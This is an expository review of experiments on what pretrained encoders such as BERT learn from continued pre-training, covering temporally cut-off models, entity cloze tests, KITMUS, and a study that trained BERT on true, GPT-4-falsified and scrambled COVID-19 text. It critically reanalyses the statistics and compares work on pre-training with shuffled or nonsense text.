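No model named a first-term president too early. The model with text up to 2020 gave the right answer for 2024, but only because it tended to repeat a recent president's name and Trump happened to win again. The 1999 model missed Clinton's victory in 1992, which its training text must have covered, so a check like this can reveal a leak but can't rule one out.

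The later models are also examples of continued pre-training. One more year of text changed the answer for 2016 from Obama to Trump, while the answer for 2008 stayed the same. The model seems able to recall a new fact, although it also answered Trump for 2020, a year it had no information about. Few facts appear in the news as often as the name of the US president, so the result is weak evidence about rarer ones.

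Training only on text from before a cutoff date need not make a model worse. On the GLUE tasks, the 1999 ChronoBERT scored 84.7 and the original BERT 84.5. But old text is scarce, and StoriesLM, an encoder trained on news up to 1963, scored 79.4. Training a separate model for every date also takes a lot of compute. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 causal models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained from scratch in about 2,000 GPU-hours.

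Later text can still get in:

- Publication dates can be wrong, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges.
- Scanned books pick up modern additions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention a model of nineteenth-century London texts that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". They also report that a model with a 1930 cutoff correctly names the US president in 1936.
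- The tokenizer may be newer than the text. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, point out that every ChronoBERT model uses ModernBERT's tokenizer, whose vocabulary may reflect words that became common later.

Gebhart and Funk avoided the tokenizer problem by training 13 scientific encoders from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, each with its own tokenizer. But the 2020 model averaged only 59.8 on their classification tasks, compared with 64.0 for the 2019 model and 63.8 for the 2021 model, and retraining it with a different random seed didn't help. They suspect an interaction between the tokenizer and that year's text. Someone who compared only the 2019 and 2020 models might conclude that training on a year of text about COVID-19 had made the model worse.

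### Entity Cloze by Date

In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested how well existing models could fill in blanks about entities that arose later. They searched Wikidata for entities with dates such as a start, announcement, discovery or introduction, and used each entity's earliest such date. They then collected sentences that name the entity from the September 2021 version of its English Wikipedia article. This gave them about 35,000 blanks for 2,106 entities from 2017 to 2021. For comparison, they added 8,000 blanks for 1,910 popular entities of any age. They left out people because a birth date is a poor guide to when texts began to mention someone.

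The dates are approximate. The set includes Gateway Arch National Park, and it dates RNA vaccines to 2020, although scientists had been experimenting with them since the 1990s.

Each hidden span comes after the entity's name and starts no more than ten words from it. Half of the spans are noun phrases, and half are random stretches of one to five words. In "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram ___", for example, the hidden span is "DNA inside the cell". To check that the answers depended on the entity, Onoe and colleagues replaced the names of popular entities with "the entity". The median perplexity of the hidden spans rose by 32.2%, compared with 25.9% without the ten-word limit.

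The experiments used T5-large, BART-large and GPT-Neo with their weights unchanged, and did not include BERT. T5 and BART use the text on both sides of a blank, as BERT does, but generate the missing words one after another. GPT-Neo is causal and received only the words before the blank. Each model processed every sentence in four forms: unchanged, with "the entity" in place of the name, with a definition of the entity in front, and with a definition of a randomly chosen other entity in front. The definitions are the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles. The random definitions show the effect of adding text that isn't about the entity.

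The table gives the perplexity of the hidden words, where lower is better. The scores are comparable only within a model.

| Model | Input | Popular | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Original sentence | 13.02 | 15.39 | 19.43 |
| T5 | No name | 18.28 | 22.35 | 26.69 |
| T5 | Random definition | 12.10 | 14.33 | 17.34 |
| T5 | Right definition | 11.04 | 11.73 | 13.60 |
| BART | Original sentence | 22.70 | 21.09 | 28.79 |
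| BART | No name | 33.33 | 30.56 | 39.25 |
| BART | Random definition | 27.69 | 25.59 | 33.74 |
| BART | Right definition | 21.10 | 17.66 | 22.00 |
| GPT-Neo | Original sentence | 28.61 | 27.81 | 33.36 |
| GPT-Neo | No name | 54.01 | 51.46 | 54.81 |
| GPT-Neo | Random definition | 39.46 | 41.03 | 45.92 |
| GPT-Neo | Right definition | 23.19 | 19.09 | 22.33 |

T5's training text, C4, comes from an April 2019 web crawl, so T5 should not have seen the entities from 2020 and 2021. For these entities, the right definition lowered T5's perplexity from 19.43 to 13.60, but a random definition also lowered it, to 17.34. Onoe and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have changed how T5 encodes positions, or that it was sometimes useful by chance. Only the 3.74-point difference between the two definitions is due to having the right one. For popular entities, that difference is 1.06.

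Onoe and colleagues conclude that the models already had some knowledge of popular entities and so gained less from a definition. That is plausible, but the popular entities differ from the unseen ones in other ways too. The 2017–2019 group is a closer comparison, and its gap is 2.60. The groups also start from different perplexities, so proportional reductions are more informative. Compared with a random definition, the right one lowers perplexity by 22% for the unseen entities, 18% for those from 2017–2019 and 9% for the popular ones. The reduction is 21% for 2018 and 19% for 2020, so there is no jump where T5's training text ends. Some of the 2019 entities may also have been unseen, which makes the cutoff inexact, but being well known seems to matter at least as much as having been seen.

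Onoe and colleagues found the same pattern with a second measure, how often the exact hidden words were among T5's ten best guesses. T5 usually missed them even with the right definition, but it did better than with a random one. The rate rose from 21.4% to 24.8% for entities from 2020 and by almost the same amount, from 28.5% to 31.8%, for entities from 2018.

In the rows without names, "the entity" replaces each name. Restoring the name of an unseen entity lowered T5's perplexity by 27%, nearly as much as for a popular entity (29%). T5 had read nothing about the Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine, for example, but the name identifies it as a vaccine and suggests that it is Russian. Onoe and colleagues note that some of the effect may be stylistic, since "the entity" is an odd phrase in an encyclopedia article. They also warn that perplexity in a given year depends on that year's mix of entities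 and sentences, and that GPT-Neo's training text included Wikipedia from March 2020, so some of the later entities were not new to it.

These results show that models can use a definition they have just been given, but not that they would benefit as much if they had read it only during training. Researchers have since tested the second case by training models on such definitions.

### Invented people with invented jobs

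*The KITMUS Test* (Arodi, Pömsl and colleagues, 2022) uses invented entities to study how models combine facts from different places. The task is to decide which person a pronoun refers to. In one passage, Servin is a judge, Kea is a baker, and they meet at a park. One of them is happy to relax after a long day "deciding cases in a law court". To work out that this is Servin, a reader needs to know both that Servin is a judge and what judges do.

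The passage always states each person's job. The three variants differ in where the model can get information about what the job involves. In the first, this information is only in the weights, from pre-training. In the second, the passage also states it. In the third, it is only in the passage, because Arodi and colleagues made up the job, the description of the work or both. Some invented descriptions combine existing words in new ways, and others use nonsense words, such as "The work of a mirituer is ehemting smorbtly".

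The main system tested, BERT4Coref, is built on BERT. After training on OntoNotes, a standard collection of texts for this kind of task, it chose correctly 43% of the time with two people and 14% with four when the passage did not explain the jobs. Random guessing would give 50% and 25%, but the system can score lower because it doesn't have to choose any of the people. After training on 2,000 KITMUS passages, it scored 99% with two people and 94% with four. None of the names, jobs or sentence templates in the test passages had appeared in the training passages, so it couldn't have memorized the answers.

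The results with four people are below, after training on 2,000 and on 5,000 passages. Chance is 25%.

| Where the job is explained | Job title | Description of the work | 2,000 passages | 5,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Real | Real | 94% | 94% |
| Weights and passage | Real | Real | 96% | 97% |
| Passage only | Real | Existing words | 48% | 78% |
| Passage only | Invented | Real | 43% | 57% |
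| Passage only | Invented | Existing words | 38% | 59% |
| Passage only | Real | Nonsense words | 25% | 27% |
| Passage only | Invented | Nonsense words | 26% | 26% |

The first row is evidence that BERT can use stored knowledge in a downstream task. Arodi and colleagues checked separately that BERT had this knowledge. When given a description of the work with a blank for the job, BERT ranked the right job above all the other one-token jobs in the test 90% of the time. Some of this could be word association, such as between "judge" and "court". Shared words, as in "firefighter" and "fires", don't explain the result, since the system did about as well without them.

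When the description was only in the passage, the system did much worse. More training helped if the description used existing words, but made almost no difference if it used nonsense words. Six human participants scored above 90% on every variant, since the nonsense phrases can be matched to each other. Arodi and colleagues suggest that BERT splits the invented words into pieces whose vectors don't help. If so, continued pre-training on facts about nonsense words could give a poor result even if BERT stores the facts. When the job titles are real, the passage also contradicts what BERT has learned about those jobs, which may make the task harder.

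Each KITMUS test passage states the person's job, for example that Servin is a judge, so the system only has to read it. Remembering a person's job would even be a disadvantage, because the same surname can have a different job in another passage. KITMUS therefore doesn't test whether new facts about an entity enter the weights. To test that, an experimenter would have to put "Servin is a judge" in the continued pre-training text, leave it out of the test passage and see whether the system still chose Servin.

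## An experiment that trained BERT on true, false and scrambled text about COVID-19

Gevers and Daelemans ran a similar test using COVID-19 instead of an invented person. They gave BERT extra masked-word training on research papers about the disease, or on versions of the papers that another language model had rewritten to state the opposite. They then fine-tuned BERT to judge claims about COVID-19. If BERT had stored facts from the papers and used them, training on the false versions should have made its judgments worse. But BERT-base's macro F1 rose from 61.76 without extra training to 64.32 after training on true rewritten text and 63.88 after training on false text.

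These scores come from the preprint that Gevers and Daelemans posted in June 2024. The *Computational Linguistics in the Netherlands Journal* published the work in 2025, according to the University of Antwerp. In an abstract for a 2024 conference, Gevers and Daelemans wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried deliberately false text in continued pre-training.

### What they expected

COVID-19 was new to BERT, so the researchers didn't have to remove text about an older entity from the training data and train a new model. That would have been costly, and they worried that removing the text might change the model in unexpected ways.

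They made three predictions:

1. BERT would judge claims better after training on text about COVID-19, especially text that resembled the claims.
2. False text would make it judge worse, and so would text from an unreliable source such as Reddit.
3. Scrambling the word order would do no harm, as earlier studies had found with other tasks, but misinformation would. More text would strengthen the effects, so that 10,000 true texts would help more than 200, and 10,000 false ones would hurt more.

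### The training texts

The true text came from LitCovid, a collection of academic publications about COVID-19. Each item was a title, an abstract or a paragraph, and the researchers used sets of 200 and 10,000 items. They also tried sets of up to a million, but the scores levelled off early, and rewriting that many items was impractical.

OpenAI's large generative model GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote the items in two ways. For the false version, it had to support the opposite position in the same academic tone and at about the same length. In one of the prompt's examples, "COVID-19 primarily spreads through respiratory droplets" becomes a statement that its transmission "is unrelated to respiratory droplets". The model was instructed not to rely on words like "not", because BERT handles simple negation badly. For the paraphrased version, it kept the meaning and changed the wording, as in "COVID-19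 mainly transmits via respiratory droplets". The falsehoods cost $148.30 to generate and the paraphrases $111.96.

The false texts differ from the originals both in what they state and in having been written by GPT-4. The paraphrases make the experiment informative because they differ from the false texts mainly in what they state.

The originals, paraphrases and falsehoods don't match perfectly, though. By the researchers' measurements, the originals had the highest perplexity and were the hardest to read, the paraphrases had the lowest perplexity and were the easiest, and the falsehoods were in between. The researchers checked a sample of GPT-4's output by hand but do not report how many reversals failed. Some academic text also has no clear opposite, such as the title "Mental health of nurses during the pandemic".

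They also used three other kinds of text:

- 10,000 Reddit comments that mention COVID-19 and are of doubtful accuracy.
- The unlabelled text of Check-COVID, the set of claims on which they later tested BERT. This is task-adaptive pre-training, in Gururangan and colleagues' terms.
- Text from two fact-checking sets on other subjects, Liar and VitaminC. They removed every item that contained a word such as "covid", "corona" or "pandemic".

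Finally, they made scrambled versions of everything except the text on other subjects, by shuffling both within each item and across the whole collection. A scrambled sentence such as "Droplets COVID-19 through respiratory primarily spreads" still shows which words appear alongside the disease but no longer makes a claim.

### The claims in Check-COVID

Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) built the *Check-COVID* set from news articles. A program searched outlets such as the *New York Times* and the BBC for passages that cite a scientific paper about the coronavirus. Eight graduate students, four in language processing and four in life sciences, then read the news paragraphs and the abstracts of the cited papers. For each claim, they either picked one from a paragraph or wrote one based on it.

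Next they wrote a second claim that contradicts the first. For example, they turned "Cloth masks offer much less protection against infection than medical masks" into "Cloth masks are just as effective at preventing infection as medical masks". They labelled each claim as supported or refuted by the abstract and marked the sentences that justify the label. The full set has 505 supported claims, 504 refuted claims and 495 with too little evidence to decide. Gevers and Daelemans dropped the last group, which left 1,009 claims.

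Pairing each claim with its opposite is a good way to test entity knowledge. The two claims about masks use nearly the same words, so a model can't separate them by topic. It has to use either knowledge about cloth masks or a hint in the wording.

The wording of the claims gives hints about whether they are true. Wang and colleagues asked the students to avoid "not" and "no" when contradicting a claim, but these words still appear in about 32% of the refuted claims and only 11% of the supported ones. Someone who knew nothing about COVID-19 could call every claim with "not" or "no" false and every other claim true, and get about 61% of the 1,009 claims right, with a macro F1 of about 57. BERT's 61.76 before any extra training is not much better.

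Wang and colleagues argue that the imbalance does little harm, because their own system did about equally well on supported and refuted claims. But that system also received the evidence, so it needed hints less.

### Does the classifier see the evidence?

How we interpret the scores depends heavily on whether BERT received the evidence along with the claim. If the input includes a sentence from the abstract that contradicts the claim, BERT only has to compare the two. It could do this just as well after training on false text about COVID-19, so a similar score after training on true text would be little evidence about stored facts. If the input is the claim alone, BERT has to rely on information stored in its weights and on hints in the wording.

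Gevers and Daelemans do not state in their text whether BERT received only the claim or also the evidence. They write about verifying facts "within given statements" and contrast this with the original task of selecting evidence, which suggests that BERT received only the claim. The low scores suggest the same. On the claims written by students, Wang and colleagues' best system reached a macro F1 of 91.55 when given the right abstracts and 76.99 when it had to search for them. But that system was based on RoBERTa-large and was also trained on other fact-checking data, so the gap from BERT's 61.76 doesn't settle the question. The rest of this section assumes that BERT received only the claims.

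### Training and scoring

For each kind of text, the researchers started from the published BERT and made one pass of masked-word training over the text. This is a small amount of training, especially for the smaller sets, which have 200 short texts each.

They then fine-tuned every model on Check-COVID with the same settings, for at most five passes. They had chosen these settings for plain BERT, which, if anything, favours that baseline. They also fine-tuned BioBERT, a version of BERT-base that other researchers had trained further on biomedical papers.

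The researchers used five-fold cross-validation because scores on the benchmark's own test set varied too much. They divided the claims into five parts, fine-tuned on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. They ran the whole procedure with five random seeds, which control random choices such as the starting weights of the new output layer. Each reported score is therefore an average over 25 fine-tuning runs.

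The paper doesn't specify whether a claim and its opposite always went into the same part of the split. If they didn't, BERT might be tested on "Cloth masks are just as effective" after learning that a nearly identical claim is true, and judging by similarity would give the wrong answer. The paper also doesn't specify whether the task-adaptive text included the claims used for testing.

### The scores

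The table gives each model's macro F1. An asterisk marks a score that Gevers and Daelemans found to differ significantly from that of BERT-base without extra training.

| Extra training text | BERT-base | BERT-base, scrambled text | BERT-large | BERT-large, scrambled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.76 | | 65.56 | |
| Biomedical papers (BioBERT) | 66.48* | | | |
| Fact-checking text, other subjects | 62.64 | | 63.16 | |
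| Check-COVID's own text | 64.96* | 62.60 | 65.04 | 65.00 |
| 200 originals | 58.76 | 64.60* | 65.12 | 64.88 |
| 200 paraphrases | 64.92* | 64.52* | 64.88 | 65.08 |
| 200 falsehoods | 64.80* | 64.16* | 63.56 | 64.48 |
| 10,000 originals | 60.72 | 63.24* | 66.28 | 64.08 |
| 10,000 paraphrases | 64.32* | 65.08* | 65.64 | 66.56 |
| 10,000 falsehoods | 63.88* | 64.00* | 66.00 | 64.28 |
| 10,000 Reddit comments | 64.56* | 64.60* | 65.48 | 65.72 |

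Training on the original research papers did not help BERT-base. Its score fell by 3.00 points after training on 200 papers and by 1.04 after 10,000, although neither drop was significant. Training on versions of the same 10,000 texts that GPT-4 had reworded without changing their meaning raised the score by 3.60 points. Training on scrambled versions of the originals also raised it, by 2.52 points with 10,000 texts and 5.84 with 200. BERT-base's gains from the reworded and scrambled texts therefore did not come from facts that the originals lacked.

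BioBERT, which came out in 2019, before COVID-19 was known, has the highest score for BERT-base. Its training text probably included a good deal about viruses, vaccines and masks, and some of that may help with the claims, but it can't have learned any facts about COVID-19 itself.

Training on Check-COVID's own text raised the score by 3.20 points, while training on fact-checking text about other subjects raised it by 0.88, which was not significant. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that the text has to be about the right topic. That is plausible, but the two scores are only 2.32 points apart, and this difference may not be significant even though one gain was and the other wasn't. If the Check-COVID text consisted only of claims, it included each claim and its opposite without indicating which was true. BERT could have learned the vocabulary of the claims from such text, but it could hardly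 have learned which claims were true.

None of the extra text made a significant difference to BERT-large. Of its 17 further-trained versions, five scored above the version without extra training and 12 scored below it. Falsehoods did not harm it more than they harmed the smaller model, although the researchers had thought they might, because a larger model might memorize more.

### The content effect

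The most useful number in this experiment is one that Gevers and Daelemans do not single out. Call it the content effect, the difference in downstream score between training on true text and training on matched text that states the contrary:

$$\text{content effect} = F_{\text{true}} - F_{\text{contrary}}$$

Here $F$ is the macro F1 on the claims. GPT-4 wrote both kinds of text in the same academic style, about the same disease and with much the same vocabulary, so whatever BERT gains from getting used to the vocabulary and style should cancel out. If BERT stores the facts and uses them, the effect should be positive, with true text raising the score and false text lowering it.

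With 10,000 texts, BERT-base scored 64.32 after training on the paraphrases and 63.88 after training on text that contradicted the research papers, so the content effect is 0.44 points. The baseline scored 61.76, which means the paraphrases raised the score by 2.56 points and the contradicting text raised it by 2.12.

Comparing the falsehoods with the originals mixes the effect of the facts with the effect of GPT-4's writing. It would give a very different answer, 60.72 − 63.88 = −3.16, which would make it seem that BERT learned more about COVID-19 from the falsehoods.

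The same subtraction is possible for the 200 texts, for BERT-large and for the scrambled versions:

| Model and text | 200 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, readable | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| BERT-base, scrambled | 0.36 | 1.08 |
| BERT-large, readable | 1.32 | −0.36 |
| BERT-large, scrambled | 0.60 | 2.28 |

The differences between the true and false versions could be noise. Scrambled paraphrases and scrambled falsehoods make no claims and differ slightly in wording, but their scores differ by 1.08 points on average, compared with 0.38 for the readable versions. The third prediction, that more training text would widen the gap between true and false, also fails. The gap grew negligibly for BERT-base, from 0.12 to 0.44, and changed sign for BERT-large.

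### How much could be chance?

The scores vary a lot between random seeds. For BERT-base, the standard deviation across seeds ranges from 0.98 points for the 10,000 scrambled falsehoods to 5.99 for the 10,000 scrambled originals. The baseline's standard deviation is 3.52, so its five-seed average of 61.76 has a standard error of about 1.6 points ($3.52/\sqrt{5}$).

The number of claims also limits the precision. An accuracy near 65% on 1,009 claims has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 1009}$, or 1.5 points. The difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Testing both models on the same claims makes the comparison more precise, because claims that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

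For this reason, Gevers and Daelemans used McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the claims that exactly one of the two models got right. If one model alone was right on $b$ claims and the other alone was right on $c$, the test checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain. The researchers also report Cohen's $g$, the better model's share of these disagreements minus one half. For BioBERT against plain BERT, $g$ is 0.20, so BioBERT was right in 70% of the disagreements.

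It is unclear which of the 25 runs per model these tests used. BioBERT's $g$ of 0.20 and $p$ value of 0.010 imply roughly 45 disagreements and a lead of about 18 claims. But its average recall is 4.2 points higher than plain BERT's, which would be a lead of about 42 of the 1,009 claims. The test therefore probably covered only part of the predictions, and another part might have given a different $p$ value.

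The researchers compared 18 versions of BERT-base with the same baseline and counted a $p$ value below 0.05 as significant. With 18 tests, about one would pass by chance even if no text had any effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028.

Only two of the reported results pass it, the improvements from training on 200 falsehoods ($p$ = 0.001) and on 10,000 scrambled, unreadable paraphrases ($p$ = 0.002). Training on the 10,000 readable paraphrases gave a $p$ value of 0.03. The results table has 14 asterisks, but the appendix lists only 12 $p$ values. It omits those for the 10,000 scrambled originals and the 10,000 scrambled falsehoods.

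Bonferroni is a strict correction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tolerates a small share of false positives among the results it accepts, would keep 11 of the 12, two of them only narrowly. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain all the gains. However, the gains are not independent, because they are all measured against the same baseline. If that baseline were two points too low by chance, most of the gains would shrink to about a point or less.

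An unlucky baseline would not affect the content effect, because the baseline isn't used to calculate it. Gevers and Daelemans report no significant difference between BERT-base's results after training on true and false GPT-4 text, but they give no $p$ value for this comparison, the most important one in the study. A rough calculation from the seeds gives the 0.44-point difference a standard error of 1.9. The range within two standard errors is about −3.4 to 4.3, which includes both zero and effects larger than the whole 2.56-point gain.

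Pooling the four content effects for readable text gives a somewhat more precise estimate, an average of 0.38 points with a standard error of about 0.8 if the seeds were independent. An average effect much above 2 points is therefore unlikely, at least for these claims and texts.

How much this result rules out depends on how many of the claims could be judged true or false from the training text. Suppose 200 could, and BERT got 90% of those right after training on true text and 30% right after training on false text. The difference would be 120 claims, or about 12 percentage points, which the experiment would have shown clearly. If only 30 could, the difference would be 18 claims, or 1.8 points, which could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers do not report how many claims the LitCovid texts bear on.

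### Robust to misinformation, or nothing retained?

Gevers and Daelemans read their results as a sign that continued pre-training of BERT "is robust against misinformation". They suggest that GPT-4's text is easier to learn from because its language is more standard, and that continued pre-training mostly teaches BERT which words belong together in a document. They add that people who work on subjects with little text usually leave out social media because it is unreliable, but that the Reddit result suggests they might not have to.

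The paper's first research question was whether BERT uses entity knowledge to check facts, and the paper concludes that relevant entity knowledge "generally helps". The results don't support this. Text about COVID-19 helped BERT-base in most cases, but it helped about as much when it was false or scrambled. The original LitCovid text, the only kind that was both accurate and written by experts, did not help.

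The word "robust" could also mean two things. A model might learn that some text links COVID-19 to respiratory droplets and other text denies it, and still judge claims well, which would be a useful kind of robustness. Or it might finish training with no more facts about COVID-19 than it started with, so that the false text had no new knowledge to damage. The researchers acknowledge the second possibility among their limitations, saying that the link between continued pre-training and entity knowledge is indirect and that the models may not have retained information from the new text. They also say that more false text might eventually do harm.

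The second interpretation is much less reassuring for anyone training on unreliable text. If BERT failed to learn the falsehoods only because it was trained on them once, it could learn them through longer or more repetitive training. The million-text trial doesn't test this, because it used only original papers.

The scores on Check-COVID can't distinguish between the two readings. Gevers and Daelemans found no pattern in a sample of BERT's errors, and they recommend probing the models directly in future work. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of larger generative models, takes this approach. The researchers train models further on text in which a set share of the statements, from 10% to 100%, is false, then compare how strongly a model prefers the true and the false completion of the same prompt. The equivalent for BERT would be to check, before any fine-tuning on claims, whether "droplets"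 became a more likely answer after training on the true texts than after training on the false ones.

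## Why training text without usable facts can still raise scores

In the COVID-19 experiment, false and scrambled text raised BERT-base's score about as much as true text did. This can happen because much of what helps a model predict hidden words has nothing to do with facts. Other researchers have removed grammar, or even meaning, from training text, and models usually still benefit from it, though not on every task.

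### What else the text can teach

The simplest possibility is that training improves the vectors for word pieces. Training on any text that often mentions COVID-19 will adjust the vectors for the pieces of its name, even if everything the text states about the disease is wrong. To check whether this explains a gain, an experimenter could repeat the continued pre-training but let only the word-piece vectors change. If the score rose by as much as before, the gain didn't require changes to the layers above. The vectors could still have picked up some facts, so the experimenter would also need to train on false text.

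In *Towards Meaningful Paragraph Embeddings for Data-Scarce Domains*, Herrewijnen and Craandijk (2023) added nine words, such as "applicant" and "prosecutor", to the vocabulary of a multilingual BERT. They trained it for 40 minutes on 85 MB of text from human rights cases, then froze it and trained a separate classifier on its vectors to predict which rights a state had violated. F1 rose from 1 to 39 for the right to liberty and from 22 to 47 for the prohibition of torture, but fell from 53 to 2 for the protection of property. That drop looks more like the result of an unstable classifier than of lost knowledge of property law, and they report no repeated runs. They also changed both the vocabulary and the weights, so it is impossible to tell from the scores which change helped.

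A model can also learn which words occur together, for example that "fever" and "quarantine" often appear near "COVID-19". Shuffling the words within each document preserves these patterns, while drawing words at random from the whole collection destroys them. If training on the shuffled documents raises scores and training on the randomly drawn words does not, the gain depends on which words occur together.

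Style is harder to separate from subject, because medical papers tend to share both. One could compare training on papers about an unrelated subject with training on informal text about the subject being tested. If papers about soil chemistry helped BERT judge claims about COVID-19 as much as papers about the disease did, style would be a good explanation for the higher scores.

Some of the benefit of extra text might come from practice on short inputs, since claims are much shorter than the passages of up to 512 tokens in BERT's original training. Training on the same articles cut into pieces of different lengths would test this. Models pick up information about length even from meaningless text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained a small classifier to estimate a sentence's length from a model's vectors. The classifier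 was right 78.9% of the time for a model trained on ordinary text and 86.7% for one trained on words drawn at random.

The extra training might also give fine-tuning a better starting point, whatever the text is about. If so, unrelated or meaningless text should raise scores too, and fewer fine-tuning runs should fail.

### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues mainly tested how much word order matters. They trained RoBERTa-base from random weights on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia, the same kinds of text that BERT learned from. In one version of the text, they shuffled every sentence so that no word kept its position. In another, they kept some runs of four words intact and shuffled the rest around them. In a third, they drew words at random from the whole collection, which preserved how common each word was but removed any connection between neighbouring words. They then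 fine-tuned every model on normal sentences.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Normal text | Four-word runs kept | Words shuffled | Random words | No pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 92.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 66.9 | 62.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 73.6 | 70.9 | 68.5 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
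| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Do two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same? | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 52.5 | 35.3 | 31.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

Training on shuffled words lowered the average score on tasks measured by accuracy by 3.3 points, while training on random words lowered it by 18. Pre-training on text without grammar therefore still gives most of the benefit for these tasks, as long as words from the same sentence stay together. Shuffling hurt grammar judgment most, although those scores vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 for the normal model. It also lowered scores by about five points on the sentence pairs with nearly the same words, where word order often determines the meaning.

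The models pre-trained on shuffled words seem to have learned word order from the fine-tuning examples. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled those examples too, accuracy dropped noticeably on all but two of the tasks. The damage is much easier to see without fine-tuning. In sentences with a blank for the verb, the normal model preferred the correct singular or plural form 91.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the model trained on shuffled words and 50% for guessing.

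Shuffled text can still convey some facts. A model trained on "Ireland Dublin of is capital the" could still learn to fill in "The capital of Ireland is ___". Shuffling does more damage to a statement like "Cloth masks protect less than medical masks", because the same words in another order can state the opposite. The random words come closer to removing facts altogether, and on most tasks the model pre-trained on them did only slightly better than one with no pre-training.

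### Nonsense and artificial languages

Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, pre-trained RoBERTa-base on several kinds of sequences and then fine-tuned it on eight of the GLUE tasks, all in English. The average score was 0.54 without pre-training and 0.72 after pre-training on English. Random tokens gave 0.58, Java code 0.56 and the amino acid sequences of proteins 0.55. Text in Kannada, an Indian language, gave 0.67, and an artificial language with no meaning gave 0.66.

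A short program generates the artificial language. At each step, it either adds a new random word or repeats the most recent word it hasn't yet repeated, which produces sequences like "dog tree tree dog". To fill in a blank, the model has to find the other copy of the word. Chiang and Lee infer that this teaches the model to handle nested structure and connections between distant words.

A model pre-trained on the artificial language may mostly learn to match words. About 60% of the artificial language's total gain comes from a single task, rating how similar two sentences are, and similar sentences often share words. Pre-training on either the artificial language or English gave a score of 0.76 on that task, compared with 0.17 without pre-training. On the other seven tasks together, the artificial language produced only about 45% of the gain from English. It did not help with judging grammar,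 where English raised the score from 0.13 to 0.34, or with recognizing positive film reviews. Chiang and Lee fine-tuned with a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Another of Chiang and Lee's experiments shows how much word vectors can matter by themselves. When the artificial language had only 50 different words, the average score fell to 0.54, the same as with no pre-training. Nearly all the English words in the tasks still had untrained vectors. They then copied the 50 trained vectors over the roughly 29,950 untrained ones, so that hundreds of unrelated words shared each vector. The average rose to 0.62, even though the copied vectors can't have held any facts about the words that received them.

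Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, tested whether pre-training on nonsense helps a model write summaries. They made up 5,000 three-letter words, such as "aaa" and "baa", and strung them together at random. They trained T5-small, a model that generates text, on 100,000 examples of this nonsense, using tasks such as copying the sentence that contains a certain keyword. They then fine-tuned it to write real summaries. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, measure how many words its summaries share with the reference summaries.

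| What the model summarises | No pre-training | Nonsense | Same exercises on Wikipedia text | Published T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN and *Daily Mail*) | 9.9 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Basketball statistics | 4.0 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 |
| News, in very short summaries | 15.5 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 29.2 |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 24.7 |

Training on nonsense produced an average of 95% of the published model's gain on the first two tasks, but only 37% on the last two. Real words helped most clearly on the film reviews, where the same exercises worked better on Wikipedia text than on nonsense.

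Krishna and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of pre-training comes from a better starting point for later training. On the first news task, copying seems to be an important part of that starting point. A model pre-trained to write out shuffled sentences in their correct order later scored 28.6 on the task, while a model pre-trained to write only the order, without the sentences themselves, scored 7.2.

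All these models started from random weights, which limits how far the results apply to BERT. A new network has to learn even how to copy a word, so many kinds of structured text may help it. BERT can already copy words, and scrambled text might damage what it knows about grammar. The gains from scrambled text in the COVID-19 experiment are more direct evidence for BERT, though they are small and noisy. Artificial text isn't a reliable aid for new networks either. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining: It Doesn't Always Help* (2026) covers training on artificial bracket sequences in languages including English, Czech and Albanian.

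### Facts matched at random

Some researchers have tried to give BERT facts more directly, by looking up each name in a text and adding what a database holds about it. K-BERT inserts the facts into the text, while ERNIE adds a vector for each entity inside the network. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked whether systems like these use the facts. During both fine-tuning and testing, they replaced the matching fact with a random one from the same database, or with random numbers.

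Replacing the matching facts with random facts or random numbers made almost no difference to the scores. In finding names in medical text, K-BERT's F1 was 94.0 with matching facts, 93.9 with random facts and 93.8 with random numbers, compared with 92.5 for plain BERT. In labelling what kind of thing a phrase refers to, ERNIE scored 75.3, 75.4 and 75.1 respectively, compared with 73.6 for plain BERT. Comparing only plain BERT and the version with matching facts would have suggested that the facts helped. Fu and colleagues took the plain BERT scores from earlier papers but ran the versions with matching and random facts five times each, so the gains over plain BERT are less certain than the comparison between those versions.

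The researchers argue that a database with millions of entries is too complicated for the model to learn to interpret during fine-tuning, so any facts it receives act as noise. Noise can still raise the score because it varies the training examples, which makes them harder to memorize. Consistent with this, the gap in scores between matching and random facts generally shrank as the researchers added more facts for each name.

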